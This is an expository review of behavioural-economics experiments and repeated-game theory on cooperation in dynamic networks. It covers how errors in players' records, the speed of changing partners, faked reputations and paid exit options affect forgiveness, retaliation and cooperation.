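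More frequent chances to change partners raised cooperation only slightly, and the difference was not significant with errors (p = 0.071) or without them (p = 0.345). This contradicts the better-known result of Wang, Suri and Watts in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, where groups of 24 cooperated more when they could propose and delete links more often. The payoffs may explain part of the disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' game, even two defectors earned points from their link, as Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cooperation in an Uncertain and Dynamic World*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper.

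Researchers also disagree about how much records matter when people can change partners. David Melamed, Ashley Harrell and Brent Simpson concluded from an experiment that the chance to change partners drives cooperation by itself, and that reputation affects only whom people choose. *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks* (2018), a reply, disputes this. Across his three studies, Gallo ranks knowledge of everyone's record and the absence of errors among the main causes of high cooperation, and the updating rate as secondary.

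### Whom people kept and whom they took back

Gallo and colleagues classed records as poor (none or one actual cooperation in the last five rounds), mixed (two or three) or good (four or five). Players removed links to partners with good records in about 2 per cent of cases, and proposed links to people with good records in about 90 per cent.

Errors left far fewer people with good records. In the 2020 version without errors, 62 per cent of the decisions about whether to keep a partner concerned someone with a good record and 27 per cent someone with a mixed one. With errors, the shares were 32 and 52 per cent, so players were most often deciding whether to keep a doubtful partner. These figures combine the two speeds, but most of the decisions come from the fast treatments.

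In the fast treatments, players were more generous to people with doubtful records when errors were possible. The odds that they would remove a link fell by 61 per cent for partners with poor records and by 56 per cent for those with mixed records. A player who would have dropped such a partner half of the time without errors would do so about 30 per cent of the time with them. The odds of proposing a link to a person with a poor or mixed record more than doubled, which would raise a 25 per cent chance of an offer to about 42 per cent. All four effects are statistically significant. In the slow treatments, the effects on link decisions were not significant, probably because a player who trusted the wrong person might have to wait many rounds to leave.

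The results for poor records also hold when a poor record means at most two cooperations, and when forgiveness includes accepting a proposal from someone with a poor record.

Whether players were right to be this generous depends on how likely a partner with a doubtful record was to be a defector. In the fast treatment with errors, about 44 per cent of people chose to defect in round one. If they were all steady defectors and everyone else was a steady cooperator, a partner who had cooperated three times out of five would have a 12 per cent chance of being a defector, and one who had cooperated twice would have a chance of about 80 per cent. A cooperator with a 37.5 per cent cut-off should therefore keep the first partner and drop the second.

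Real players were less consistent than this. Errors increased their patience with poor records about as much as with mixed ones, although bad luck rarely explains a poor record. Some players may have believed that people with poor records had been retaliating against others. With errors, a cooperator linked to a steady defector also lost an average of 3.5 points a round instead of 5, so players may have had less reason to drop such partners.

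Players who had just cooperated were more likely than defectors to drop a partner with a poor record, and less likely to offer a link to someone with a poor or mixed one. The two cut-offs predict this difference because a defector loses less from a bad partner.

In the fast treatments, players were also quicker to drop a doubtful partner whose proposal they had accepted than one to whom they had proposed a link. Across all treatments, links lasted 6.8 rounds on average when both players had proposed them and 5.6 when one had proposed and the other had accepted. One possible reason is that people accept some partners reluctantly and are then less patient with them.

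### How cooperators lost touch with one another

To measure clustering, Gallo and colleagues divided players by their first choice of the game, calling those who chose to cooperate "innate cooperators". There were between 6.6 and 6.9 of them in the average group. If H is the share of cooperators' links that go to other cooperators, and w is the cooperators' share of the group, the index of clustering is

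(H − w) / (1 − w)

In the fast treatment without errors, cooperators made up 57 per cent of the group and 62.5 per cent of their links went to other cooperators, which gives an index of 0.122. With errors, the index fell to −0.006 (p = 0.046).

If twelve people formed links at random, the clustering index would average −1/11, or about −0.09, because nobody can have a link to themselves. Gallo and colleagues instead treat an index of zero as the absence of clustering. Measured against −0.09, cooperators still clustered slightly when errors were possible, though errors cut the clustering by more than half.

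In the fast treatment, players who had opened by defecting gained from errors, with an average of 6.3 links when there were errors and 5.3 when there were none. Players who had opened by cooperating had 7.0 and 6.8. The labels "innate defector" and "innate cooperator" are loose, though, because in the fast treatment without errors "innate defectors" still cooperated in 56 per cent of rounds, compared with 77 per cent for "innate cooperators".

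The loss of clustering directly explains only a small part of the fall in cooperation. In the fast treatment without errors, players chose to cooperate about 68 per cent of the time. About 51 per cent of links joined two players who meant to cooperate, compared with about 46 per cent if links had formed without regard to behaviour. With errors, players chose to cooperate about 56 per cent of the time, and the two shares were 32 and 31 per cent. Weaker sorting therefore accounts for about 4 of the 18 percentage points by which the share of cooperative links fell. Most of the rest comes from people choosing to cooperate less often, though having more defectors as partners may be one reason they did so.

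### Weaker retaliation

To measure retaliation, Gallo and colleagues took players who had cooperated in one round and estimated how much more likely they were to defect in the next when more of their partners had defected.

People retaliated in all four treatments, but less strongly when errors were possible. In the fast groups without errors, a player's odds of switching to defection were about 6 times as high when half of the partners had defected as when none had. With errors, they were about 2.7 times as high. In the slow groups, they were 10 times as high without errors and 5 times as high with errors.

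Retaliation was weaker with errors, but defection was no less common. Players in the fast groups were more likely than without errors to switch to defection when few or none of their partners had defected, and less likely only when more than about half had. Defectors therefore had less retaliation to fear, and cooperators had less to gain from cooperating.

Errors would flatten the response even if nobody became more tolerant, because some of the defections players see are accidents and a sensible player allows for them. The evidence is also weaker for the slow groups, where the flattening is significant at the 5 per cent level only when the analysis accounts for players' positions in the network. The 2020 version concluded that errors did not affect retaliation in slow groups.

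### Defecting from behind a good record

Gallo and colleagues use the term opportunistic play for deliberate defection by a player with a good record. They measured how often players with at least four cooperations in their last five actions chose to defect. Errors raised this rate from 16 to 30 per cent in the fast groups (p = 0.021) and from 14 to 33 per cent in the slow groups (p = 0.009).

A natural explanation is that players with good records could pass off cheating as accidents, but there are others. People in general defected more when errors were possible. In the fast groups, defections rose by about 12 percentage points as a share of all choices, nearly as much as the 14-point rise among players with good records. Some players with good records may also have been retaliating, which the measure doesn't separate from cheating.

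Errors also give some people better records than they deserve, but this probably matters little. If half of the players intend to cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent, whatever their records, errors would raise the rate of defection after a good record only from about 17 to 18 per cent.

Even in a game without errors, players could defect occasionally with little risk of being dropped. Someone who defects once every five rounds always has four cooperations on record, and partners almost never left people with such records.

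### Does patience shield defectors?

When two people play only each other, misplaced patience hurts only the patient player. In a network it also hurts others, because a cooperator who keeps a link to a defector makes defecting more profitable, and the defector goes on defecting against every other partner.

Suppose a player has seven partners who all cooperate. Without errors, cooperating earns 21 points a round and defecting earns 35. Defecting earns 25 points with five partners left and 20 with four, so it earns less than cooperating with all seven only after three have left, with or without errors. If each partner privately gives the defector the benefit of the doubt, three may never leave.

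In the fast groups, players who started by defecting kept 78 per cent as many links as the others in the treatment without errors, and 90 per cent as many in the treatment with errors. By this calculation, steady defection would be unprofitable only if that figure were below 60 per cent. Link removal was therefore too weak a punishment to deter defection by itself in either treatment, and errors weakened it further.

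Leniency can therefore help two people recover from an accident and still help defectors in a group. But the experiment supports the claim about groups only indirectly. Gallo and colleagues varied the errors and the updating rate, not the players' patience, so they could not see how the same groups would have done with stricter members. They also did not reveal players' intentions in any treatment, as Rand and colleagues did for pairs, so they could not tell how much of the patience came from doubt.

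The results about links come from regressions of players' choices about partners whose records arose during play. The regressions control for age, attitudes to risk and trust, among other things, but partners with poor records may have differed between treatments in ways their records don't show. In the comparisons of cooperation and welfare, each group counts as a single observation because its members influence one another. With eight groups per treatment, only large differences are likely to be statistically significant. All the players were students at the same university.

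Other evidence suggests that patience with defectors can raise cooperation if somebody organises it. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, researchers trained a computer program to recommend which links people should make or break, and tested it on 208 people in 13 groups playing for money. By the end, cooperation averaged 77.7 per cent in these groups, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose links never changed.

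The program moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up mostly of cooperators instead of isolating them. A defector there has few people to exploit and sees a lot of cooperation. A further test with 224 people confirmed that this approach works without the trained program. In the Singapore groups, by contrast, patient players acted separately and left defectors with six or seven partners each, many of whom were also defecting. The two games differed, however, and the study with the program examined how to encourage defectors to cooperate, not how to judge records that might contain accidents.

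### Records that players can fake

A record may also be doubtful because its owner has changed it. Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini studied this in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (2016). Seven groups of twenty people played a network game for 30 rounds. Players could see how many times each current or potential partner had cooperated in the last five rounds, but not in which ones, and could drop partners or propose new links.

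In one treatment, players could pay 4 points a round for each false cooperation they added to their displayed count. Everyone knew this was possible, but no one could tell which counts were false. Cooperation survived, but honest players were worse off because dishonest ones deceived them.

Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, then simulated the game with larger populations and up to 100 rounds. Half of the simulated players were cheaters, who defected 30 per cent of the time and bought enough points to look at least as good as their neighbours. Displayed scores averaged about half a point above the true ones. The laboratory pattern persisted, but this is limited support because the researchers had chosen the settings to reproduce the experiment.

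Horvath, Qiu and Kovarik got a much worse outcome from a similar experiment in *The Fragility of Reputation while Sustaining Cooperation under Manipulated Information*. According to their preprint, *The Fragility of Reputation under Manipulated Information*, cooperation was high and stable when players saw true records and could choose their partners. When players could pay to alter their records, most of the cooperation disappeared. Also letting players check whether records were true did not restore it, because they seldom did so and often checked the wrong people.

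The payoffs may help explain why cooperation survived in Antonioni and colleagues' game. A cooperator earned 7 points from another cooperator and nothing from a defector, the same as from having no link. Trusting a liar therefore lost a player no points, which made patience with doubtful partners much safer than in the Singapore experiment, where a cooperator lost 5 points each time a partner defected.

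## Does the benefit of the doubt shrink when a bad partner cannot be left quickly?

In the Singapore experiment, errors made players significantly more patient with doubtful partners only in the fast groups. Gallo and colleagues attribute this to waiting times. In slow groups, a given pair waited 11 rounds on average for its next chance to change its link, compared with two in fast groups. A player in a slow group who trusts a true defector may therefore stay linked to them for much of a 25-round game. On this account, players in slow groups give less benefit of the doubt because they lose more when they misjudge a partner.

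### Two mistakes that last equally long

The explanation covers only one of the mistakes a player can make, but a player who drops an unlucky cooperator also has to wait for the next chance to correct the mistake. With errors, a link between two well-meaning players is worth 2.1 points a round to each, while a cooperator linked to a steady defector loses 3.5 points a round. The table shows how many points a cooperator loses on average from each mistake before the next chance to correct it, if the game does not end first.

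| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Average wait for a given pair** | 11 rounds | 2 rounds |
| **Points lost by keeping a defector** | 38.5 | 7.0 |
| **Points lost by dropping a cooperator** | 23.1 | 4.2 |
| **Cut-off chance that the partner is a defector** | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The cut-off stays the same because slower updating multiplies both losses by five and a half. A decision about a link matters only until the pair's next chance to update, when the player can reverse it, so a link worth keeping for one round is also worth keeping for eleven.

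This argument requires that a player can learn as much about people after dropping them as before, and can get them back. The first condition held almost completely, because players saw everybody's recent record, whether or not they were linked. A dropped partner's record was missing only the rounds in which that person had no links.

The second condition held less well, because a player can remove a link alone but needs the other person's consent to restore it. If nine in ten attempts to win back a cooperator succeed, a player loses slightly more by dropping one, and the cut-off rises to 40 per cent. But it rises equally at both speeds, so the need for consent doesn't explain why slow groups would be less patient.

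### If dropping someone were final

The explanation works better under different assumptions. Suppose a player learns a partner's type only while the two are linked, and nobody can restore a broken link. The player gains 1 point from each round with a cooperator and loses 1 point from each round with a defector. There are 25 rounds left, and one round together reveals the partner's type.

Keeping a cooperator is then worth 25 points. Keeping a defector loses 1 point a round until the next chance to leave, which takes W rounds. If q is the probability that the partner is a defector, the player should keep the link when (1 − q) × 25 is greater than q × W, so the cut-off is

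25 / (25 + W)

In a fast group W is 2, and the cut-off is 93 per cent. In a slow group W is about 10 (slightly less than 11 because the game may end first), and the cut-off is 71 per cent. A player should therefore give a partner a trial if the chance that the partner is a cooperator is at least 7 per cent in a fast group, or nearly 30 per cent in a slow one. With the experiment's gains and losses of 3 and 5 points, the cut-offs are 88 per cent in a fast group and 60 per cent in a slow one.

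These numbers only illustrate the argument, since neither assumption holds in the experiment. A doubtful partner is worth trying because they may turn out to be a cooperator, but a slow exit makes the trial longer and increases the possible loss. In Singapore, players could see someone's record without being linked to them, so they did not need a trial to learn whether that person cooperated. The assumptions are often more realistic outside the laboratory. For example, a customer who drops a supplier usually stops hearing how reliable the supplier is. An experiment could test the explanation by hiding the records of unlinked people in some groups at each speed.

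Players may also have behaved as if dropping someone were final, even though it wasn't. In a slow group, a pair that has just had a chance to change their link with 15 rounds to go has a 24 per cent probability of never getting another. But that probability is the same whether the player keeps the link or removes it.

### Were the slow groups really different?

An effect that is significant in the fast groups but not in the slow ones could still be the same size in both, so the table compares the two estimates directly. It gives the effect of errors on the log odds of each decision, with standard errors in brackets. The last column is the fast estimate minus the slow one. Its standard errors combine those of the other two columns, which is valid because different people played at each speed.

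| Decision | Slow | Fast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dropping a partner with a poor record** | −0.397 (0.394) | −0.949 (0.375) | −0.55 (0.54) |
| **Dropping a partner with a mixed record** | −0.372 (0.323) | −0.820 (0.207) | −0.45 (0.38) |
| **Offering a link to someone with a poor record** | 1.684 (1.760) | 0.789 (0.393) | −0.90 (1.80) |
| **Offering a link to someone with a mixed record** | 0.145 (0.341) | 0.763 (0.205) | 0.62 (0.40) |

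None of these differences is significant, since a difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. The largest, for offers to people with mixed records, is about 1.6 times its standard error (p = 0.12). Three of the four are in the direction the explanation predicts, and the fourth is in the opposite direction.

The slow estimates are also very imprecise. Errors reduced the odds that a slow player would drop a partner with a poor record by an estimated 33 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 69 per cent to a rise of 46 per cent, which includes the fast estimate of a 61 per cent fall. Errors raised the odds that a slow player would make an offer to someone with a poor record by an estimated factor of five, but the interval runs from odds about a sixth as high to odds about 170 times as high. One reason is that slow players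 made far fewer link decisions. The slow regressions use 381 to 754 decisions each, and the fast ones use 1,009 to 3,735.

One of these results changed between versions of the study. In the 2020 version, Gallo and colleagues found that errors made slow players significantly more forgiving of poor records (1.929, standard error 0.891, p = 0.030). They concluded that slow players were quick to leave a bad partner but willing to give a second chance to somebody they weren't yet linked to. The 2022 estimate is similar in size, but its standard error is twice as large. The 2020 version allowed for similarity between decisions by the same person, while the 2022 version allowed for similarity between decisions in the same group. The later method is more cautious and probably better, since group members influence one another. It is still unclear whether slow groups were forgiving, and the 2022 result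 is not good evidence that they weren't.

### More patience with known defectors

An appendix to the 2022 paper compares the updating speeds directly. Fast updating significantly reduced the odds of dropping a partner with a poor record, by 75 per cent when errors were possible and by 64 per cent when they were not. It also reduced the odds of dropping a partner with a mixed record by 45 per cent when errors were possible, but had no effect when they were not. Speed did not significantly affect offers of new links in any of the four comparisons.

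So players in slow groups were less lenient. But the gap was already large without errors, when every recorded defection was deliberate, and errors widened it only by an amount that could easily be chance. Doubt about intentions therefore doesn't explain most of fast players' greater patience with poor records. The lack of any effect on offers also weakens the explanation that slow players are less lenient because they would be stuck with a bad partner, since a slow player who offers a link to a defector is stuck as well.

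Part of the gap may come from differences in which links remained. All players started out linked to each other. By round six, the first round in the analysis, about 68 per cent of pairs in a slow group had never had a chance to change their link, compared with 6 per cent in a fast group. A player in a slow group who dropped a bad partner was often using the first opportunity to do so. In a fast group, a link to a bad partner had usually survived several chances to cut it, so a player who still had one was likely to be tolerant or to have a reason for keeping it.

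The data on how links began fit this account. In slow groups, players' odds of dropping a partner with a poor record were about 3.6 times as high if the link dated from round one as if they had proposed it themselves. In fast groups, there was no such difference for poor records, and players were less likely to drop an original partner with a mixed record than one they had chosen.

Slow players also had less cooperative partners. When errors were possible, players chose to cooperate about 44 per cent of the time in slow groups and 56 per cent in fast ones. A mixed record is weak evidence either way, so this difference gave slow players more reason to suspect a partner who had one.

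### Retaliating instead of leaving

Players in slow groups retaliated more than those in fast groups, whether or not errors were possible. The difference in how strongly players responded to their partners' defections was significant when errors were possible (p = 0.015) and marginal when they were not (p = 0.10). Gallo and colleagues describe this as substitution, meaning that people punish by defecting when chances to leave are rare and leave instead when such chances are common.

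Leaving is a weak response to defection in a slow group. Even a player who drops a bad partner at the first chance waits 11 rounds on average. In a fast group, a player who drops a bad partner at only 18 per cent of chances (2/11) waits just as long on average. The delay also encourages defection. By the earlier calculation, a player with seven cooperating partners earns more by defecting until three of them have left. If all seven want to leave, that takes about six rounds in a slow group and little more than one in a fast group. All seven can retaliate in the next round, however, because they don't have to wait for the computer to give them a chance.

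"Substitution" is slightly misleading, though, because slow players were more likely than fast ones both to retaliate and, when they had the chance, to leave. Such chances were rare. Gallo and colleagues conclude that errors reduced cooperation in slow groups mainly by weakening retaliation, whereas in fast groups they also weakened the threat of being dropped.

*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* reports a related pattern across networks that give people different amounts of control over their links. In the more fixed networks, people copied both cooperation and defection from their neighbours. In the more changeable ones, defection still spread, but people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did.

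### Delay in the theory of repeated games

Economic theorists have mostly studied delay between players who cannot leave, for whom a slower response can be an advantage. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes that seem alike: making players more patient, shortening the period for which they are committed to an action, and reporting information sooner. The three are equivalent if players see each other's actions perfectly. If monitoring is imperfect, more patience always helps cooperation, but shorter periods and faster reports make it harder when players are already patient.

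Late information can help in the game from the earlier sections, which has a cost of 2, a benefit of 8 and an error rate of 1/8. If reports arrive every round, each reported defection must lower a player's score by about 2.3 points, as calculated earlier. Because of accidents, this punishment takes an average of 0.25 points a round from a player who means well.

Now suppose that reports arrive every second round, and that the partner punishes only if both actions came out as defections. Two accidents in a row have a probability of 1/64, and one deliberate defection raises this to 7/64. Because punishment is now so rare, it has to be much harsher, about 21 points. A well-meaning player's expected loss is again 0.25 points, but over two rounds instead of one, so the delay halves the loss per round.

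The method fails with three rounds between reports, because the punishment would have to be 191 points and a player can lose at most 36 in this game. It also requires that players not learn between reports how their actions came out. Someone who knew that the first action had come out as cooperation could defect in the second round without any risk. Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, found that the outcome when periods become very short depends on how the signals change with the length of the period.

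The review strategies in Roy Radner's *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (1985) also rely on collecting evidence before acting. For example, an employer adds up a worker's results over a long stretch, then starts a new review if the total is good enough or a penalty phase if it isn't. In a 20-round review that tolerates up to five defections, with an error rate of 1/8, a player who always means to cooperate fails 3 per cent of the time. A player who cheats in five rounds fails 69 per cent of the time. Near the end, however, a player with few recorded defections can cheat safely, and one who has already failed can no longer avoid the penalty by cooperating. A review of this length would also outlast most of the eight-round games at Harvard.

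The Singapore players received information every round, but those in a slow network had to wait to act on it. The wait didn't give them better evidence, because the screen showed five past actions however long a pair had been waiting. Slow players therefore had the drawbacks of a long review period without its main benefit, a longer record.

Information sometimes arrives late, and at different times for different players. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, give the example of two friends who live far apart and send each other gifts by post. If a gift hasn't arrived, the friend may not have sent it, or it may still be on its way. Someone who retaliates at once may be punishing a friend for a postal delay, and the friend, who doesn't know the gift is late, will see an unprovoked defection.

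Their solution is to wait until the evidence must have arrived. Suppose that every signal arrives within K rounds. The players split the game into K + 1 threads and respond in each thread only to what happened in that thread. If K is 1, they respond to odd rounds only in odd rounds and to even rounds only in even rounds, so both players have seen a move before either reacts to it. Sufficiently patient players can sustain any cooperation with lags that they could sustain without them.

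They do have to be more patient, because punishment comes later. In the game without accidents, Grim sustained cooperation if the continuation probability was at least 1/4. With threads, this condition applies to the probability of surviving K + 1 rounds:

(continuation probability)^(K + 1) ≥ 1/4

At a continuation probability of 7/8, players can cope with lags of up to nine rounds. With longer lags, the relationship is too likely to end before anyone responds to a defection.

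This assumes that players know when the evidence will be complete. If some signals may take arbitrarily long or never arrive, no waiting period is entirely safe, and Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers need further assumptions. In one version, there are two players, and the signals that arrive are almost perfect. In another, the players can also send each other messages. Under these conditions, giving the benefit of the doubt for a fixed time and then acting is compatible with deterrence, because both sides know when the waiting will end. In a slow network they do not know this, because chance decides when a pair may act, and the wait may be one round or twenty.

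### Updating speed when records are exact

Experiments without errors disagree about how much the speed of changing partners matters. In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) found that people maintained a high level of cooperation, mainly by leaving defectors and linking to cooperators, when 30 per cent of pairs could be updated each round. Cooperation declined when only 10 per cent could be updated, which is close to the slow rate in Singapore. This suggested that the chance to change partners might not help below some threshold rate.

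Wang and colleagues tested many more rates to look for a threshold and found none. In their 12-round online games, players could make up to one, three or five partner changes after every round, every third round or every sixth round. One change every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly above the level in fixed networks. Faster updating raised it further, but with diminishing gains.

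A low rate may have been enough because these players chose whom to act on. Someone who could make one change every three rounds never had to wait longer than that to leave their worst partner. In Singapore, a slow player made more link decisions, one a round on average, but the computer chose which partner each decision was about, and the wait for any particular partner was 11 rounds. So how often players can change links is a poor guide to how long they are stuck with a defector.

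Wang and colleagues also found leniency unrelated to doubt. With their first set of payoffs, cooperators who could update their links every round accepted about 40 per cent of proposals from defectors and rarely dropped them, although each such link lost them a point a round. They could make only a limited number of changes, and dropping a defector saved 1 point a round, while adding a cooperator instead gained 4.

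The researchers then raised the loss from a link with a defector to 5 points and made two defectors lose a point each. Removals rose from 10 to 22 per cent of all changes, and in seven of the nine games with these payoffs, cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in nine of the 12 rounds. Allowing 23 changes a round, enough to reconsider every other player, worked no better than allowing five. A player may keep a known defector because they have too few chances to leave, or because they have a better use for those chances.

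A third experiment found that updating can also be too fast. Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, studied 1,529 people in 90 online networks and found that cooperation was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people preferred to have many of them, even with defectors. When links changed too quickly, defectors re-attached themselves faster than cooperators could drop them, and the cooperators began defecting in return.

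Shirado and colleagues had no accidents in their records. Accidents would probably make it easier for dropped defectors to find new partners, since errors made players in the fast Singapore groups more willing to offer links to people with doubtful records. A dropped defector in such a group soon gets another chance, and is more likely to meet someone willing to believe that the defections were accidents.

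## What changes when leaving is final or has a price?

The players in Singapore could drop a partner and win them back later. Outside the laboratory, leaving is often final, and it can cost or earn money, as when a firm pays a manager to leave. If partners sometimes defect by accident, final exits will end some partnerships in which both people meant well.

How much players lose by leaving after the first defection depends on how many points they get afterward. Consider a game where cooperating means giving up 2 points to give the partner 8, with a continuation probability of 7/8 and an error rate of 1/8. Both players always mean to cooperate, but the partnership ends for good after the first actual defection. If they get nothing after leaving, each can expect about 16 points in total, compared with 31 for two tit-for-tat players and 40 for two generous tit-for-tat players. They would need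 about 3 points in every remaining round after leaving to match tit-for-tat, and nearly 5 to match generous tit-for-tat, compared with an average of 5.25 per round while the partnership lasts.

Leaving does have one advantage over retaliation when outcomes are noisy, because nobody can mistake it for an accident. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015), in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options*, note that if partners can't see each other's effort, a player who stays and does less may just look unlucky.

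### A partnership that either side can end

Wilson and Wu gave 291 people at the University of Pittsburgh a choice between retaliating and leaving. In each round, two partners secretly chose to cooperate (work hard) or defect (do nothing), and then learned whether their joint project had succeeded. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time if both cooperated, 50 per cent if one did and 10 per cent if neither did. The partners split $5 after a success and $2 after a failure, and cooperating cost $1. On average, each partner earned $1.47 if both cooperated and $1.15 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator earned $0.75 and the defector $1.75.

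After each round, there was a 4/5 chance that the next round would also pay, so a game paid for five rounds on average. In most groups, either partner could end the partnership, and both then received a fixed payment each round. This payment ranged from $0.75 to $1.35 in steps of ten cents. In one set of sessions, neither partner could leave. Each person played with two partners at once, so that those who left one partnership would usually still have something to do.

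A player who expects only defection earns $1.15 by staying and defecting, so nobody should leave for less than that. If leaving pays more, nobody should stay in a partnership where both always defect.

Cooperation can't be sustained if leaving pays too well. Suppose partners cooperate until a round fails and then leave. Secretly defecting once gains 28 cents and raises the chance of failure from 2 to 50 per cent. If leaving pays $1.25, a break-up costs a player about $1.02 in future earnings, so the extra risk costs 0.48 × 4/5 × $1.02, or 39 cents, which is more than defecting gains. If leaving pays $1.35, a break-up costs only 56 cents and the extra risk 21 cents, so defecting is profitable.

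### What people did with the exit

The table covers all games. The last column gives the share of rounds two to five in which the partnership still existed.

| Payment for leaving | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation while together | Still together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No exit** | 49% | 42% | 100% |
| **$0.75** | 63% | 58% | 97% |
| **$0.85** | 63% | 55% | 98% |
| **$0.95** | 83% | 74% | 94% |
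| **$1.05** | 63% | 58% | 75% |
| **$1.15** | 51% | 53% | 79% |
| **$1.25** | 60% | 59% | 76% |
| **$1.35** | 53% | 52% | 74% |

An exit option raised first-round cooperation from 49 to 63 per cent on average (p = 0.045), even though almost nobody used the cheapest exits. Wilson and Wu suggest that the option may prompt people to think ahead. Gaudeul and colleagues object to an earlier version of the study because cooperation tends to fade, so partnerships that end early, which contribute mostly early rounds, could inflate the average for cooperation while together. This problem would not affect the first-round figures.

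The size of the payment for leaving had no significant effect on how often people cooperated while they were together, but it did affect how they punished. Among players who had cooperated and seen the round fail, 4 per cent left when leaving paid less than $1, and 27 per cent when it paid more. In the groups with the higher payments, 25 per cent defected and 48 per cent cooperated again.

People started to leave often when the payoff for leaving reached $1.05, although defecting together paid $1.15 on average. This is probably because defecting together paid only $1.00 nine times out of ten and $2.50 otherwise, so cautious players may have preferred a certain $1.05.

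This mistake reduced earnings. On a scale where mutual defection counts as 0 and mutual cooperation as 100, partnerships averaged 47 when leaving paid less than $1. The estimate falls to 24 at $1.05, then rises by about 10 for every ten cents added to the payment. It rises because people lost less from each break-up, not because they cooperated more.

Wilson and Wu also estimated strategies from the last ten games, using the method that Fudenberg and colleagues had used.

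| Share of players whose strategy is | No exit | Leaving pays under $1 | Leaving pays over $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lenient** | 10% | 36% | 38% |
| **Forgiving** | 28% | 28% | 26% |
| **Willing to leave** | 0% | 5% | 34% |

Being able to leave made people more lenient, though the difference from the group without an exit was significant only when leaving paid less (p = 0.048, against 0.114 when it paid more). The lenient share includes people who always cooperated. The share of strategies that return to cooperation after punishing hardly changed. When leaving paid well, Grim disappeared from the estimates, and people instead used strategies that cooperate until a set number of failures and then leave, which is also a permanent punishment.

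### How much patience does a failure deserve?

A failure in this game is strong evidence against the partner. When a player has cooperated, the chance of failure is 50 per cent if the partner defected and 2 per cent if the partner cooperated, so a failure multiplies the odds of defection by 25, while a success only halves them. Suppose a player starts with a 40 per cent suspicion that the partner always defects, about the share of people who did not open with cooperation when leaving paid $1.25. A failure in round one should raise the suspicion to 94 per cent, but a failure after five successes should leave it at 37 per cent.

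Whether to stay also depends on the payment for leaving. If it is $1.25, staying with a well-meaning partner earns 22 cents a round more than leaving, and staying with a defector earns 50 cents a round less. A player who stays until the next failure gains about $1.02 in total if the partner means well and loses about 83 cents if the partner is a defector, so staying is better if the chance that the partner is a defector is below 55 per cent. This cut-off falls to 36 per cent if leaving pays $1.35, and rises to 69 per cent if there is no exit and the player can only retaliate.

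Staying after a failure in round one isn't worthwhile at any of these payments, but staying after a failure that follows five successes is, unless leaving pays $1.35. The calculation assumes that the partner stays too, but a well-meaning partner has seen the same failure and may leave first.

### When one side gains from the break-up

In three further treatments, Wilson and Wu paid the two partners different amounts after a break-up. The table compares the last ten games of these treatments with those in which both received $1.25.

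| Payment after a break-up | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in rounds 1–5 | Still together in rounds 2–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1.25 each** | 57% | 42% | 70% |
| **Leaver $1.25, partner $0.75** | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| **Leaver $1.25, partner $1.35** | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| **More cooperative partner $1.25, other $0.75** | 89% | 83% | 94% |

When leaving paid more than being left, 89 per cent of people left in round one, ending their partnerships before either person had a chance to be lenient. If both left at once, a coin toss decided who got the $1.25, so each averaged $1.00, less than they would have earned by always defecting. But anyone who expects their partner to leave does better by leaving first.

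When the person who was left got ten cents more than the person who left, each player had a reason to wait for the other to end a bad partnership, and people mostly stayed and defected. After a failed attempt to cooperate, 9 per cent left and 49 per cent defected, compared with 27 and 25 per cent when leaving paid both partners the same amount above $1. Only 3 per cent of players used strategies that return to cooperation after punishing.

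Under the most successful rule, when a partnership ended, the computer gave the higher payment to the partner who had actually cooperated more often. After a failed attempt to cooperate, 67 per cent of people cooperated again. These partnerships scored 77 on the efficiency scale, more than those in any treatment with equal payments.

The rule for ties may explain some of this patience. If both partners had cooperated equally often, a coin toss decided who got more. Leaving an unlucky cooperator therefore paid $1.00 on average, while leaving a defector paid $1.25, so people had a reason to be sure their partner was a defector before they left. Defectors also lost more from a break-up under this rule.

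However, a real judge could not see everything the computer saw. Wilson and Wu suggest testing whether the result holds with a human judge or incomplete information. Each of the unequal treatments also had only two sessions and fewer than 30 people.

### People who left because they expected to be left

In the Jena experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, players could leave and come back. In each round, 316 people chose between a joint project and a solo one, saw what their partner had chosen, and then decided how much effort to make, from 0 to 10. If both chose the joint project, it succeeded with probability

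√(total effort / 22)

A successful project earned each partner 20 points on average, minus that partner's effort. Partners saw whether the project succeeded but never learned each other's effort. A pair had a 95 per cent chance of staying matched after each round.

The researchers varied the payoff from the solo project. In one treatment there was no solo project, and in another it earned nothing. In the other three, it worked like the joint project but with only one person's effort, plus a bonus equal to 0, 2 or 4 units of effort.

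| Solo project | Rounds spent together | Payoff together | Payoff from solo project | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 7.9 | – | 7.9 |
| **Earns nothing** | 98% | 8.0 | −1.1 | 7.9 |
| **No bonus** | 87% | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| **Bonus of 2** | 63% | 8.2 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| **Bonus of 4** | 30% | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

Making it easier to leave lowered average payoffs because people left partnerships that were better than working alone. The drop was significant in the two treatments with a bonus. Easier exit did not improve the partnerships that survived, which earned about 8 points in every treatment.

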